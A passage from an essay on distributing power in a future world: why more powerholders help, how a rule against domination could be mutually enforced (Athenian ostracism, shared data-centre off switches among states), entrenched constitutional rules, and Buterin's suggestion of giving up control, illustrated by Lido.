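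Sharing power among more people also makes it easier to pay for things that everyone values a little. If each person values a dollar spent on a shared good at a thousandth of a dollar spent on themselves, a deal in which everyone contributes a dollar is worthwhile only with more than 1,000 people. Powerholders who disagree may also correct one another's mistakes, while a lone dictator could surround himself with flatterers. Forethought thinks most of that benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred.

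These figures rest on guesses. Forethought puts the share of deeply committed people anywhere between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million. It also assumes that doubling the resources devoted to good ends doubles their value, and leaves out the unfairness of excluding most of humanity. Its author suspects that the best number is higher than the models' estimates. A group that seized power together would also be much less varied than the same number of people chosen at random.

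The estimate weakens the case for rivalry as the main safeguard. Ten independent dictatorships might have only ten powerholders, while a democratic world government could have billions of voters. But in the model, powerholders own resources that they can use or trade as they wish. A committed minority of 1 in 10,000 would gain little from having a vote if the majority decided how to use all the resources.

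### Enforcing a rule against domination

A rule that nobody may dominate the world needs an enforcer, and an enforcer strong enough to defeat any offender might dominate the world itself. Mutual enforcement avoids this by giving the task to everyone the rule protects. In the fifth century BC, for example, Athenians could vote each year to exile one man for ten years. The system worked less well when the strongest men cooperated. Around 416 BC Alcibiades and Nicias, who both risked exile, had their supporters vote together to exile a lesser politician, Hyperbolus, and Athens never used the procedure again.

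States could enforce a limit on one another by sharing control of off switches for their data centres. Suppose any three of ten members could turn off another member's computers. An offender would escape only if at least seven of the other nine refused to act, but three hostile members could shut down an innocent one. If the threshold were seven, three allies could protect an offender by refusing to act. The lower threshold is safer if a wrongful shutdown is easier to reverse than permanent domination. No member would need to be stronger than the rest, but the arrangement would fail if one could secretly build chips without a switch. It would still depend on independent powers and on rules for how they restrain one another.

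Another proposed answer is to make permanent only the rules that keep the system open to change. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the division of the country into states, but allows parliament to change most other provisions. A court still has to decide which changes are forbidden, and a ruler could capture it or persuade it to reinterpret the rules. An open system would also leave people free to multiply and expand, so the fastest-growing way of life could still take over without breaking any rule.

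Buterin suggests that people who build something dominant should give up control of it. He cites Lido, a service that pools its customers' money to help run the Ethereum blockchain and handles about a quarter of all the money committed this way. Its customers can delay decisions they dislike and withdraw their money before those decisions take effect. But Lido had a reason to share control that a world ruler would not have, because its customers could already go elsewhere.
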